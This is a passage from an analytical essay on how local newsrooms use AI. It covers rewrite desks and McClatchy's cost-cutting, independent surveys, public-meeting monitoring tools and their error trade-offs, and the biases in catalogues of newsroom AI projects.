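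The desk also costs money. Advance Local's *AI Rewrite Specialist* advertisement listed the Cleveland.com job at $65,000 to $70,000 a year. If each reporter gains one day a week, a specialist working five days has to serve more than five reporters before the newsroom gains working time overall. Even with only five, the exchange might be worthwhile. Drown grew up in Lorain County, and the specialist came from a sports beat in Austin, Texas, so her hours in the county are presumably worth more to readers than his at a keyboard.

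In the paper's earlier experiments, AI tools increased coverage without saving reporters time. The newsroom had adapted tools to look for story leads, give editing feedback and help with first drafts. They turned up more stories than anyone expected, and reporters ended up typing more than ever, according to CJR. One tool, which scanned transcripts of school board meetings, led Drown to a story about an overcrowded high school that she might otherwise have missed.

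Quinn also says that AI is improving the paper's finances and helping it keep staff. By his count, a tool that turns reporters' podcasts into articles brought in more than 10 million page views in 2025, though he hasn't said how much those views were worth.

### McClatchy cuts first and automates afterward

McClatchy is in a much worse situation than The Independent. It owns 29 daily newspapers in 14 states, including the Miami Herald and The Kansas City Star, and laid off more than 90 journalists in September 2026. On November 6, executives told the remaining staff that local journalism was no longer a viable business model and that the company would adopt an "AI-native operating model" (Keierleber, 2026, *After gutting newsrooms, McClatchy plans to rebuild itself around AI*). Paid digital subscribers had fallen 17% in a year and unique visitors 39%.

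Under the plan, called Project Catalyst, AI agents will take over repetitive tasks throughout the company, including in finance and legal review. The chief operating officer, Jeff Dorsey, put the defenders' financial argument plainly when he said that one aim was to "provide cash, frankly, to keep the business afloat".

An unnamed person close to the decision told The New York Times that the McClatchy layoffs were not about AI. TheWrap's *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI* describes a memo in which management blamed a 41% fall in consumer revenue while spending on local news stayed flat. The president of the NewsGuild, the journalists' union, replied that the figure "needs to be verified". By the company's account, lost revenue led to the layoffs, and AI is a way to carry on with fewer people.

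McClatchy had already tried using AI to produce more stories. Its "content scaling agent", built on Anthropic's Claude, rewrites a reporter's finished article at different lengths for different audiences. Eric Nelson, the vice president of local news, told staff in March 2026 that "we need more stories and we need more inventory", according to TheWrap's *‘More Stories, More Inventory’*. By May the tool had produced more than 1,000 stories and 7 million page views, executives said in a meeting described in Straight Arrow's *Newspaper chain’s executives tell journalists to accept AI or face ruin*.

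The AI versions drew seven million page views, while McClatchy's sites had about 200 million unique page views in a single quarter. If advertisers paid $20 per thousand views, which is an assumption and perhaps a generous one, the AI versions would have brought in $140,000. Revenue had fallen by $34 million in a year. Executives also said that in April four of the five most successful AI versions had beaten the human-written originals, but this is weak evidence about the several hundred others.

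The harder question for the defenders is what McClatchy will do with the savings. In August, *How AI Is Being Used to Paper Over a Local News Crisis*, in What's New in Publishing, reported the company's defense that it had 35 more reporter positions than a year earlier. The layoffs came a few weeks later. The November meeting concentrated on four new websites about true crime, the coastal South, the outdoors and college sports, which carry AI-generated articles and sponsored content. Kristine Sherred, a food reporter in Tacoma who chairs the Washington State NewsGuild, said she and her colleagues came away thinking the plan "wasn’t about news". McClatchy is attending to its business model, but it seems to be becoming a company that does less local journalism.

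By contrast, Dean Littleton, president of media at the broadcaster Scripps, says that AI will let the company move resources from producing newscasts to original reporting, and that its stations will have more reporters, according to TV Tech's *Scripps' Digital First Approach Brings Increased Focus on AI in the Newsroom*. Scripps announced this along with the loss of 268 news jobs. In late October it cut 431 workers nationwide, and its Cincinnati station is losing six of its 12 photographers, according to WVXU's *A new beginning for WCPO, or beginning of the end?* (2026), a critical opinion piece. Scripps may still hire the reporters, and a count in a year would show whether it had.

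### What independent researchers have found

Every time or productivity figure so far comes from a company that chose the tool. The best independent evidence is the Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms*, which surveyed a broadly representative sample of 1,004 journalists between August and November 2024. Of these, 56% used AI in their work at least once a week, 27% used it less often and 16% had never used it. Most of this use was modest. About half used AI for transcription or captions at least monthly, but only 10% used it to write first drafts. Although 60% said their newsroom had integrated AI to some extent, they overwhelmingly called the integration "limited".

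The survey also asked about the defenders' central claim, that AI relieves journalists of dull work. Frequent AI users were more likely than others to feel that they spent too much time on low-level tasks. They were no happier with the time they had for complex and creative work, and journalists who didn't use AI at all were the most satisfied.

A survey taken at one moment can't show whether the AI use or the dull work came first. Journalists swamped with dull work may have turned to AI because of it, and might be worse off without it. The researchers offer this explanation, along with another, that AI creates dull tasks of its own, such as writing prompts and checking output. They do conclude that AI had not yet freed frequent users from low-level work. The survey answers also predate Bulletin and Cleveland's rewrite desk.

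Ezra Eeman, who leads WAN-IFRA's AI in Media initiative and does not oppose the technology, favors the second explanation. At a 2026 forum covered by Gupta, he said the promise was more time for creative work, but in many cases the systems "introduce new steps in the workflow rather than removing them". This is his observation rather than a measured result. In *AI is reshaping newsrooms, but not in the same way*, Bucy and Jalalian Ebrahimi (2026) call the time journalists spend checking AI a "verification tax".

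The work of checking AI output probably varies a great deal between tasks. The BBC has a tool that rewrites local stories in its house style, a job that can take 30 minutes by hand, and an editor can check the result against the original story. Checking a summary of a 35-page planning document is harder. An editor can quickly confirm that a café mentioned in the summary appears on page 33, but has to read the other 34 pages to find out what the tool missed.

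No controlled study seems to have measured how many hours AI saves in newsrooms. Interview studies mostly record what journalists believe or hope. In *They Think AI Can Do More Than It Actually Can* (2026), every local journalist interviewed saw automation as an advantage that would save time on routine work. Dutch journalists called AI a "time saver" in *On Controlled Change* (2025).

Researchers who tested tools with journalists got more mixed results. *How can AI agents support journalists' work?* (2025) describes TeleFlash, a system that summarizes posts on the messaging service Telegram and cites the original messages so that reporters can check them. Journalists hardly took part in the pilot, and the researchers concluded that a tool has to meet an immediate, clearly felt need before people will use it.

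The closest thing to a trial is a four-week study in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools* (2025). Two American TV journalists each made three short news videos and chose to use an AI scriptwriting tool for all six, which suggests they found it helpful. But they had to edit about half the scripts, and the researchers traced four of the six major problems in the finished videos to the AI. The study had only two participants and no videos made without the tool for comparison, so it can't show whether they saved any time.

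### What a fair test would measure

A fair test would count all the time a story takes, including time that other people spend on it. For a drafting tool, the net saving per story is:

time by hand − (time to prompt and draft + time to check + share of drafts that fail × time to redo one)

Reach's figures can be used to illustrate how much checking and redoing drafts matter. A job that takes nine minutes by hand takes 90 seconds with Guten, a saving of seven and a half minutes. Suppose that the 90 seconds covers only the drafting, that an editor needs three minutes to check each draft, and that one draft in five needs redoing by hand. The average time with the tool is then 1.5 + 3 + 1.8 = 6.3 minutes, and the saving falls to 2.7 minutes. If checking takes six minutes, the tool is slightly slower than doing the job by hand. The checking time and failure rate here are invented, but any newsroom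 could measure its own over a few weeks.

The test would need to assign stories to the tool at random. If reporters choose, enthusiasts will use it more and hand it the easy stories, so the comparison will partly measure differences between reporters and between stories. Cleveland.com could run such a test without much trouble by tossing a coin for each set of notes to decide whether the tool or the reporter writes the story. The test should also count published errors, since a newsroom can always save time by checking less.

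The other half of the test is how the newsroom used the hours it saved. It could record how many meetings its reporters attended, how many people they interviewed in person and how many stories came from their own reporting, before and after it adopted the tool. It would also have to report its payroll, because an owner who saves 100 hours a week and then cuts two or three reporters saves money without giving readers more journalism.

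### Objections from staff and unions

Much of the conflict in newsrooms is about who benefits from efficiency. When Quinn wrote of reporters' "busy work", a staff member told Oremus and Nover that it "used to be someone else’s job". Others feared that the paper was turning into a content farm, or that young reporters would miss the training that comes from writing. One had tried to use AI and was still criticized in a performance review for not using it enough.

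Quinn replies that a reporter and an editor review every AI draft. He told CJR that the goal is neither to cut jobs nor to increase output. He has suggested giving the rewrite job to recent graduates so that they learn what makes a good story. This might work, but editing a machine's draft may not teach them the same things as writing a bad draft themselves and having an editor heavily revise it.

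Many journalists also object that giving up writing would reduce them to stenographers, according to the American Press Institute's *Being ‘Team Human’ when talking about AI*. Aimee Rinehart, who manages AI projects at the Associated Press, argued that reporting and writing are separate skills that one person rarely has, and that many editors would prefer an AI-written article to a human-written one. She may well be right about the editors, but some reporters discover through writing that they don't yet understand the story, and giving their notes to an AI to write up removes that check.

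The disputes have gone furthest at McClatchy. Some reporters told Straight Arrow that they lost time fixing the content scaling agent's errors. Others objected to seeing their bylines on articles they hadn't written, and more than 30 journalists at the Sacramento Bee said they would withhold their names. In April 2026, unions at the Bee, the Miami Herald and The Kansas City Star filed grievances alleging that the company had broken contract rules on advance notice of any "major technological change". The Washington State NewsGuild, which represents 31 workers at four papers, later struck for a day over pay and limits on AI.

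Management has responded with both reassurance and pressure. The company's guide to the tool compares it to a word processor and emphasizes that humans must review its output, according to TheWrap. Nelson warned that "defiant" journalists would fall behind. In May, Greg Farmer, the executive vice president of local news, asked staff whether they would rather see the business ruined than changed. The question is serious at a company losing so much revenue, but it leaves out the possibility that a particular change won't help.

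Union contracts make a difference in how AI stories are credited. At the Miami Herald, where the contract gives reporters control over their bylines, AI versions carried the label "produced using AI based on original work by" the reporter, according to TheWrap's *McClatchy Journalists Revolt Against AI*. The Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, which had no union, credited such stories as "reporting by" the original reporter, with a note about AI assistance. Its journalists have since started a campaign to unionize.

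Other companies have had similar arguments. Journalists at two Ohio papers owned by USA TODAY Co. withheld their bylines for 14 days in a dispute over a chatbot on their sites, according to Editor and Publisher's *Journalists in Ohio withhold bylines for 14 days over journalistic integrity concerns*. Britain's National Union of Journalists accused The Guardian's management of using AI to suggest headlines during a strike in December 2024, though management disputes the details.

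The unions negotiating with McClatchy in the Pacific Northwest have sought limits on generative AI, not a ban. CJR's *The Fight over AI at McClatchy* (2026) describes how they won the company's agreement that generative AI would not interview sources or file public records requests. McClatchy refused to put an ethics policy in the contract or to promise not to publish deepfakes. It also struck out a sentence requiring human direction and editorial review for any content that generative AI creates, and proposed covering only content that AI "substantially" creates. The company already tells its staff that people must review what the tool produces, but it has so far declined to make that requirement binding for everything AI writes.

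## The view that AI should do reporting and public service that were impossible before

Some people think AI is most valuable for work that nobody was doing, rather than for saving time on existing work. They want tools that let a newsroom follow places it could never afford to cover, or that answer residents' questions, such as who owns the building they rent in. Padejski's second and third patterns describe projects like these. In the Cronkite School summary, Padejski writes that some of them let newsrooms process information "at scales previously impossible for reporters".

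This work was impossible before mostly because newsrooms couldn't afford it. The San Francisco Chronicle has 150 journalists, about half of them on local news, in a region with nine counties and more than 100 municipalities. O'Rourke, in *Hearst's new tool harnesses AI to expand local news coverage*, calls it one of the best-staffed local newsrooms in the country, yet it can't get to the scores of public meetings held there every week.

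On this view, a tool should be judged against the coverage that would exist without it. Software that misses a quarter of what happens at a council meeting would be a poor replacement for a reporter, but it may be a great improvement if no reporter would otherwise attend.

### How a public-meeting monitor works

Chalkbeat's two New York reporters have more than 40 school board meetings a week to cover, according to the American Journalism Project's *Introducing a new AI guide for local news editorial teams* (2025). If each lasts three hours, that is more than 120 hours, which exceeds the reporters' combined working week. They have used the LocalLens database to track keywords in the transcripts and find parents' concerns they might have missed. Other newsrooms have described their own monitors in more detail, and these follow similar steps.

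Every US state has an open-meetings law, and many local governments post video of their meetings online to comply with it, as *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) explains. But each city, county and school board has its own archive, and some are much easier to use than others, according to Current's *Michigan Radio project points to future of AI use in newsrooms*. A monitor therefore has to check many sites. Hearst Newspapers, which owns the Chronicle, has a monitor called Assembly that checks government sites every hour using more than 200 scrapers, programs that pull material from web pages. Connecticut Public, a public broadcaster, simplifies the task by checking only YouTube, so it misses any town that posts its videos elsewhere.

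This tedious step can make a project fail. Newspack reports that The Beacon set out to follow the Kansas and Missouri legislatures with AI, but had to change its plans because the states and their committees used so many different livestream platforms.

Once a monitor has the video, it extracts the audio and transcribes it. Assembly does this with Whisper, an open-source speech recognition model from OpenAI, which Hearst runs itself. Between May 2024 and April 2025, Assembly transcribed 13,119 hours of meetings, or about 250 hours a week, enough to keep six people listening full time. Speech recognition tends to have trouble with names, so a reporter who searches for a contractor may find nothing because the software spelled the name the way it sounded.

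The reporter then has to find the few minutes that matter. The simplest method is a keyword alert, such as the email Assembly sends a reporter whenever a chosen word appears in a transcript. Keyword alerts miss people who describe a problem in different words. A mother who tells the board that her son stands in the cold for an hour every morning may never say "bus" or "transportation". A search by meaning, like the one The Independent runs on its archive, would be more likely to find her comments.

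Connecticut Public gives more of the job to the model. Its monitor scans each transcript using the newsroom's instructions, picks up to three items that might be news, and posts short summaries in an internal Slack channel, according to Local Media Association's *How Connecticut Public used AI to uncover more local stories* (2026). The limit of three spares reporters a lot of reading, but if a meeting produces five good stories, the monitor will leave out two of them.

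Keeping the summaries short is probably wise. Columbia Journalism Review's *I Tested How Well AI Tools Work for Journalism* describes a 2025 test in which a team led by Hilke Schellmann, a journalism professor at New York University, gave four chatbots transcripts and minutes from local government meetings in Georgia, Ohio and New York. The short summaries contained almost no invented details, according to Futurism's *No AI Was Used in the Making of This Article*. The chatbots did surprisingly badly on longer ones, according to a passage from the publication Indicator reproduced in beSpacific's *Professor tested AI tools for summarization and research*. All four chatbots ran on models that are now well out of date, and newer models may write long summaries as well as short ones.

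The last step is to check the summary against the recording. Assembly's transcripts have time stamps that link to the matching moment in the video, and Hearst trains its reporters to go back to the source before publishing anything from a meeting. According to The Beacon (2026), its education reporter, Maria Benevento, has used LocalLens purely to go back to past school board meetings and confirm information.

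### What the monitors have turned up

Chalkbeat has published stories using leads and sources it found in AI transcripts, according to Nieman Lab's *Local newsrooms are using AI to listen in on public meetings*. The Progressive Policy Institute notes that reporters have also used LocalLens to find students who spoke at school board meetings and whom they might not have found otherwise.

A Minnesota story shows more clearly what such a database adds. American Public Media bought LocalLens in November 2025, when the tool was still in beta, and its sister organization MPR News uses it to follow 250 local governments (American Public Media, 2025). An MPR editor saw in a LocalLens report that the Anoka-Hennepin school district, near Minneapolis, was considering whether to stop paying for employees' Ozempic and similar drugs. No reporter had attended the meeting. An MPR reporter then searched other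 meetings, found a second district across the state with the same problem, and wrote about the trend. Pierce recounts this example in *Building audience trust*, an article labeled "sponsored" that promotes the tool, so it is presumably one of the best available. Still, a reporter would not have learned about the second district by attending the Anoka-Hennepin meeting.

Jim Haddadin, the investigative editor at Connecticut Public, says two of its highest-engagement stories of the year began as tips from the monitor. One came from a finance board discussion that seemed routine but included references to odd spending. The other came from a Hartford City Council meeting where residents complained about a prominent nonprofit.

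Some uses of these tools only save time. CT Mirror, a Connecticut newsroom with a staff of 25, has a system called Legitalk that transcribes legislative hearings and indexes them by bill and speaker. Two weeks after it went live in February 2026, a housing reporter who had to cover an eight-hour hearing anyway used it to read the hearing in two hours, according to News Machines (2026).

Judging by Hearst's numbers, people also seem to look at only a fraction of what the software collects. If meetings averaged three hours, Assembly's 13,119 hours would cover about 4,400 of them, but journalists had it produce only a little over 1,500 summaries. Perhaps they judged from keyword alerts that the other meetings could wait. None of these newsrooms has said how many leads it followed or how many produced nothing.

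### Missed items and false alerts

A monitor can miss something important or flag something trivial for a reporter to listen to. Reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other.

Suppose two reporters have 40 meetings a week to follow, as at Chalkbeat. The other numbers here are invented. Each meeting lasts three hours, and the 120 hours contain 20 items the reporters would want to know about. Each alert takes four minutes to check against the recording. The number of alerts depends on how broadly the reporters choose their keywords or write their instructions.

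| Setting | Alerts | Useful leads | False alerts | Items missed | Hours of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 24 | 12 | 12 | 8 | 1.6 |
| Middle | 60 | 15 | 45 | 5 | 4 |
| Broad | 150 | 18 | 132 | 2 | 10 |

Even the middle setting, where three alerts in four are useless, is a good use of reporters' time, because four hours of checking produces 15 leads. If the reporters spent those four hours at meetings chosen at random, they would hear less than one of the 20 items on average. Reading the agendas would help them choose better, but surely not 20 times better. Each extra lead takes more time at the broader settings, though. Moving from narrow to middle adds three leads for 2.4 hours of work, and moving from middle to broad adds another three for six hours.

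Two reporters have about 80 working hours a week between them. If it takes eight hours to turn a lead into a story, even the narrow setting's 12 leads would take 96 hours. The newsroom now has more leads than it can report, much as Cleveland's did when its tools found more stories than anyone had expected. A missed item then matters only if it was better than the ones the reporters pursued, and they can't know whether it was.

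*Participation and Representation in Local Government Speech* (2026) offers some evidence of how much a language model misses. It compares a model's list of the issues at seven California council meetings with a list made by people. The model's list included 102 of the 133 issues on the people's list, or 77%. It also had 29 that the people's list didn't, but 18 of those came from a single Santa Barbara meeting whose recording was in several parts.

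The model mostly left out or merged routine business, such as warrants, closed-session announcements and consent calendars. The researchers were interested in policy debates, and they concluded that it was reliable on the issues that mattered to them. The omissions are a little more worrying for a reporter, because a consent calendar may well include a contract that nobody wants to discuss. A council approves all the items on the calendar in one vote, usually without discussion, so software that works only from speech would detect almost nothing about the contract. The printed agenda would list it, so it would help for a newsroom to run the agenda through the software too.

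### Documents and data

The same approach works on other material that is too long for anyone to read or hear in full. Podcasts, which Padejski mentions alongside meetings, are easier to collect because most have a feed that lists new episodes. Documents don't need transcribing, but there can be an enormous number of them. The New York Times' AI team helps reporters with large releases such as the Epstein files, according to TheWrap.

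In this kind of work the model is most useful for sorting. For example, it can pick out the pages that mention a certain person or payment, which a reporter then reads in the original. Missing a relevant page is worse than selecting an irrelevant one, because a reporter quickly notices an irrelevant page but nobody reads the pages the model set aside.

In 2024, the Associated Press launched LocalLede, a tool that searches regulations from more than 430 federal agencies for ones that matter to particular places, the Progressive Policy Institute reports. A new income threshold for a tax credit, for example, can become local news once someone works out how many families in a county it affects. On a smaller scale, The Beacon's rural health reporter used ChatGPT to identify the ZIP codes that Postal Service cuts had affected most. The newsroom then targeted Facebook ads at those areas to find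 people to interview.

CalMatters' Digital Democracy is a database that flags anomalies in the California legislature. Readers found the site overwhelming, according to Newspack, so CalMatters used AI again to reduce the material to one weekly report. iTromsø's Djinn, a Norwegian data-journalism tool, is for journalists, who have more reason than most readers to work through a large database.

### Journalism as a utility

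Padejski's utility projects answer residents' questions directly rather than through stories. Outlier Media, a Detroit newsroom, runs a text-message service called TXT OUTLIER. Journalists write the content, and AI helps with a few functions, including looking up properties in the newsroom's database, according to the American Journalism Project's *From experimentation to action*. This seems a careful way to divide the work. Property records generally show who owns a building and whether the owner has paid the taxes, which can be what a tenant with no heating needs to know.

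Property taxes, evictions and restaurant inspections suit such a tool. There is normally an official record for each, with an address and a date, which the software can show residents so they can see where the answer came from. Immigration questions are much harder. The right answer may depend on someone's whole history and on a rule that changed last week, and a wrong answer could lead to that person losing the right to stay in the country. A newsroom that takes such questions needs a person to handle the difficult ones. Connecticut Public passes difficult questions to a person even for Curio, a chatbot that answers much safer questions about memberships and programs from a selected set of sources.

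Almost no parent has six hours to watch a school board meeting on a weeknight, as OpenAI's *Shelby Grossman is making school board meetings searchable with custom GPTs* points out, and a five-minute exchange about closing a school is easy to miss. Grossman, of Arizona State University's Howard Center for Investigative Journalism, has tried making meetings searchable at The Beam, an Arizona news outlet. Arizona State University's *The Beam's School Board Chatbot* describes a version that collects transcripts from school districts' YouTube channels. A parent chooses a district and asks a question. The system finds the transcript passages closest in meaning, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 writes an answer that cites them. The answers draw on the district's most recent meetings, so they may not show when the board first discussed a closure if that was two years ago.

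Other builders let people browse public meetings. Vikram Oberoi runs citymeetings.nyc alone, using software he wrote to divide New York City's public meetings, some seven hours long, into short moments with summaries. See Gov, a tool covered in the Reynolds Journalism Institute's *New tool combines AI, human judgment to create video highlights*, rates moments in a meeting video, and a person decides which to publish as clips. One journalist involved says the newsroom can't write about the city council and school board every week, and that clips keep the public informed in the other weeks.

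### Objections and the builders' replies

Mistakes are the most obvious problem. Civic Sunlight, a service in Maine, produces AI summaries of local meetings. Cochran, one of its founders, told the Columbia Journalism Review in 2025 that its model is typically 90 to 95 percent accurate, and admitted that the remaining 5 percent is a problem in a product for the public. If 95 percent accuracy means that each statement has a 95 percent chance of being right, and errors are independent, a summary with 20 statements has only a 36 percent chance of containing no mistakes. At 90 percent accuracy, the chance is 12 percent.

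Cochran and his partner responded by teaming up with the Midcoast Villager, a Maine news outlet whose reporters can use all of Civic Sunlight's summaries. The Villager's deputy manager, Alex Seitz-Wald, calls the service a "force multiplier". Involving reporters makes errors less dangerous, but it also makes Civic Sunlight more of a reporters' tool and less of a service that residents can rely on directly.

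Newsrooms have little evidence of a monitor's accuracy besides the seller's claims. *NLP for Local Governance Meeting Records* (2026), a research review, finds that suitable test data is scarce and that models trained or tested on news, legal or parliamentary text often do badly on local government records. But a newsroom can run its own test fairly cheaply. Someone could listen to half a dozen meetings, list what happened and compare the list with the monitor's, as the researchers did in California.

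Upkeep is a less visible burden. Each of Hearst's 200 scrapers depends on a website that Hearst doesn't control, and a redesign can break the scraper. Few small newsrooms have anyone to fix it. Haddadin says the tools have improved so much since Connecticut Public's first pilot in 2025 that a newsroom interested in a single council may now be able to set up something simple. Newsrooms can also share a monitor, as LocalLens's users do, but they then depend on its owner. American Public Media offers LocalLens to "select public media organizations and qualified newsrooms" and could change who qualifies.

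City Bureau, a Chicago nonprofit, has a different objection, which better software wouldn't resolve. Its Documenters program trains and pays residents to attend public meetings and take notes. Lacivita, in *AI Is Increasingly Shaping Local Journalism*, argues that residents understand the local context in ways AI can't, and that being in the room builds trust and confidence. Some Documenters have gone on to run for office. Lacivita cites a study in Grand Rapids, Michigan, in which Documenters' notes scored better than official records for readability and for including the public's voice, but the study didn't compare the notes with AI summaries.

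MPR's digital editor, Michael Olson, would probably agree that presence matters, but he says a reporter who sits through a meeting for several hours can miss the chance to talk to the people its decisions affect. The two positions are close. Lacivita would happily use AI to translate Documenters' notes or to find national trends in thousands of them, and no newsroom is going to send people to every meeting of 250 governments. But an editor who could afford to send someone to the most important meetings may stop doing so because a monitor is cheaper.

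The public tools may also struggle to find an audience. The Beacon's AI-built quizzes never caught on with its readers, according to Newspack. Werdmuller thinks a news site is the wrong place for a chatbot, except perhaps for subscribers who want to search an archive, because people who use AI already have a chatbot they ask about everything. One partial reply, from Current's article on Michigan Radio, is that a chatbot can't summarize a meeting it can't access. General chatbots have presumably become better at fetching such material since then. But if a newsroom has collected and transcribed recordings that nobody else has, the collection is valuable whichever chatbot people use to search it, and the newsroom might do better to offer it to other companies' chatbots, ideally for a fee.

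These projects also don't obviously bring in money. American newspapers' advertising revenue fell from $49 billion in 2006 to under $10 billion in 2022, according to *Participatory Journalism and Its Potential in AI-Assisted Local News*, and a few more stories about school boards won't make up the loss. American Public Media's president, Chandra Kavati, argues that careful local coverage strengthens the ties that lead people to become members and donors. Kavati has a tool to promote, but the idea is reasonable, and Connecticut Public's two popular stories are consistent with it. To test it, a newsroom would have to check whether readers of stories from its monitor were more likely to join or give than readers of its other work.

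## Whether the 160 projects represent the industry

Critics and defenders of using AI mainly to speed up existing work both assume that most newsrooms use it this way. The Field Report is easy to cite as evidence for this, but it covers only 101 organizations, and the United States alone has well over a thousand newspapers.

In the Cronkite School summary, Padejski qualifies the claim of rapid growth with "at least in what newsrooms have made public" and limits the claim of uneven adoption to "the organizations in this report". But Padejski also writes that "most newsrooms are using AI to improve existing workflows", which includes newsrooms that nobody catalogued. The 160 projects support that claim only if projects that became public resemble those that didn't, and there are several reasons to think they differ.

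### What newsrooms announce and what they keep quiet

Newsrooms are most likely to publicize tools that are new and reflect well on them. They are unlikely to announce a subscription to a transcription service, although about half of the journalists in the Reuters Institute's British survey used AI for transcription or captions at least monthly. Because the catalogue covers tools that newsrooms built, it will also tend to omit the ones they bought. Both tendencies make AI use look more inventive than it is, so routine work probably makes up even more of the industry's AI use than the catalogue suggests.

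Newsrooms have a stronger reason to keep quiet about articles that AI wrote. In a Pew survey, 56% of Americans said they would have less confidence in a news article if they knew AI had written it. *Tricky Trade-Offs on a Transparency Spectrum* (Lohn and Simon, 2025) examines how the Financial Times, where Lohn works, decides how much to tell readers, a decision that even a newspaper that wants to be open has to make. It describes practice across the industry as uneven. If newsrooms hide AI drafting, the catalogue again understates routine production work.

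Secrecy about business tools would bias the findings in the opposite direction. A publisher that uses AI to decide which readers see a subscription offer, and at what price, has no reason to tell its competitors and may prefer not to tell its readers. Padejski's finding that newsrooms have built little for their business could therefore partly reflect what they choose to disclose.

According to Werdmuller, about 20% of the projects in the catalogue are business projects. If newsrooms made business projects public only half as often as other projects, the true share would be about a third. For the true share to be about half, they would have to make business projects public only a quarter as often. Neither is impossible, but newsrooms would have to keep a lot of business projects secret for these to be their main use of AI.

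### Projects with a funder behind them

Grants affect the catalogue too, because funders and technology companies generally want people to hear about the work they support and have staff to publicize it. OpenAI's *How news organizations are using AI*, for example, describes how Le Monde put its translation style book into ChatGPT models to speed up its English edition. A newspaper that does something similar with an ordinary subscription gets no such write-up, so someone compiling a catalogue is less likely to hear of it.

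Business projects show the effect most clearly. Werdmuller found that grantees in the American Journalism Project's AI programs account for every fundraising project in the catalogue and more than half of the business projects. Twenty percent of 160 is 32, so at least 17 of these came from grantees and at most 15 came from anyone else. Without the 17, the business share falls to about 10%. (Taking out the same newsrooms' editorial projects as well would raise it a little.)

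This may be partly because the grants led newsrooms to build things they otherwise wouldn't have. Grantees are also easy to find, because funders publish their names and often write up their results. Either way, 20% is probably too high for newsrooms without such support. Secrecy makes the catalogue's business share too low and grants make it too high. Nobody has measured either effect, so it's hard to say which is larger.

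### Counting projects equally

Because each project counts once, The Independent's Bulletin would have no more weight in the totals than The Beacon's quizzes. Successful business projects are often large products, while many production tools are small, so counting projects probably makes business work look less important than measuring money or staff time would. It also gives a lot of weight to cheap prototypes, which makes the evidence look stronger for Padejski's finding that small teams can now build things quickly.

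The same rule gives an outlet with five entries five times as much influence on the totals as an outlet with one, and the outlets with five are presumably the ones with AI teams. If Padejski had asked what each organization mainly uses AI for and counted each organization once, the large outlets would have had less influence on them.

Padejski counts projects by when newsrooms launched them, so a tool that staff dropped after a month may still be in the catalogue. The number of launches can rise every year while the number of tools in use hardly changes. Counting launches probably exaggerates adoption most for experiments and least for routine tools like transcription, which people keep using because they work. Projects that fail before launch rarely become public, so the catalogue is also likely to make newsroom AI look more successful than it has been.

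### What has happened since 2025

The catalogue stops at the end of 2025, and some of the most drastic changes came later. Cleveland.com's rewrite desk started in January 2026, and McClatchy announced its "AI-native operating model" later that year. Aspen Digital describes Scripps as perhaps the clearest case so far of a major US broadcaster rebuilding its newsrooms around AI instead of adding a few tools. By August 2026, Scripps had eliminated more than 500 jobs and open roles, about 12% of its workforce, in a restructuring it expects will save roughly $100 million a year.

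A few newcomers have gone further and handed most of the work to AI agents. The news site Arab48 summarizes a Reuters Institute article on five such projects. At Redazione Zero in Italy, agents choose, write, check and publish the stories, and no person reviews them first. The publisher, a software developer, decides on corrections and sets the rules that ban crime coverage and normally require two independent sources. Moj Kraj in Croatia follows more than 2,000 sources, such as town websites and utility companies, to cover more than 124 towns. According to the article, there are about 30 such projects worldwide.

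Because of these developments, the end date is a problem mainly for Padejski's conclusion that AI has not fundamentally transformed how journalism is produced, distributed or funded. It matters less for the finding about efficiency, since Scripps and McClatchy are both using AI largely to cut costs.

### J·Index and other inventories

The figure of 30 comes from J·Index, a database that Katya Gorchinskaya, a media consultant and former journalist from Ukraine, started building in January 2026. By September it held 3,326 cases, about 20 times as many as the Field Report. According to Langer (2026), in *What 3,326 documented AI cases reveal about how little AI has changed*, Gorchinskaya finds cases through her own research, by directing an AI coding agent to search for countries and types of tool missing from the database, and by automatically monitoring about 20 trade publications and industry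 sources. She says she checks every search result by hand. Each case has 20 fields, including the organization, the country, the funder and a link to the source.

Her threshold for including a case is very low. One journalist taking up one tool is enough. She then places each case on a five-stage scale, adapted from one used at the drug company Moderna:

1. People have access to a tool but don't use it regularly in production.
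2. A team or department uses it regularly.
3. The newsroom measures the results and makes improvements.
4. The newsroom has rebuilt its workflow around AI and changed people's roles.
5. AI has led to a new business model, a new structure or entirely new products.

In *Why your AI survival plan should start with a smile*, Gorchinskaya (2026) analyzed an early set of 725 cases from 80 countries and placed 71% of them at the first two stages. Editorial production and workflow made up 66% of the cases. In the larger September database, 348 cases (about 10%) involved commercial functions, and only 35 (about 1%) came from organizations that had reorganized their business around AI. These findings agree with Padejski's.

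The 71% is a share of cases, but the subheading on Gorchinskaya's own article presents it as a share of newsrooms. A newsroom that has built one entirely new product and also uses nine simple tools would contribute one case at stage five, the top stage, and nine at the low stages. If every newsroom were like this, 90% of cases would look basic even though every newsroom had reached stage five. If Gorchinskaya used the same low threshold for the early set, that threshold also guaranteed many simple cases.

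J·Index includes cases from as early as 2012, which lowers the percentage classed as reorganization, because few newsrooms could have reorganized around AI before ChatGPT. However, the roughly 30 agent-run projects seem to belong at stage five. If most of them are among the 35 reorganization cases, hardly any established news organization has reached that stage.

Other collections include case studies from JournalismAI, a project at the London School of Economics, and a tracker from FIPP. Case studies help explain how a newsroom built something, and a tracker helps readers follow what publishers announce, but neither is designed to estimate how common a practice is. Before ChatGPT, the Associated Press surveyed American newsrooms on their readiness for AI, in an initiative funded by the Knight Foundation. According to The Journalist's Resource, the AP received 192 responses from news leaders,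 then interviewed people at 25 newsrooms. Its March 2022 report concluded that most newsrooms needed to automate basic information such as high school sports scores.

| | Size | Coverage | Where the information comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Field Report | 160 projects at 101 organizations | Launches from late 2022 to the end of 2025 | Publicly known projects, plus interviews |
| J·Index, early set | 725 cases | 80 countries | Gorchinskaya's research |
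| J·Index, September 2026 | 3,326 cases | More than 130 countries, from 2012 | Research, AI-assisted searches and trade publications |
| Associated Press survey | 192 responses | Every US state, Washington, D.C., Guam and Puerto Rico | Answers from news leaders |

Padejski calls the Field Report "one of the first systematic catalogs" of what newsrooms built with AI. J·Index went public more than three months earlier and is far larger. Scoop's *World’s First Index To Monitor Media Use Of AI JournalismTechnologies* announced another project, in which a think tank asked media companies worldwide to fill in a survey about their use of AI. The Field Report was not the first attempt to measure AI in the news, and Padejski doesn't say it was. "One of the first" is fair because the Field Report is an early example of a searchable catalogue limited to projects since ChatGPT.

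### Why two inventories can share a mistake

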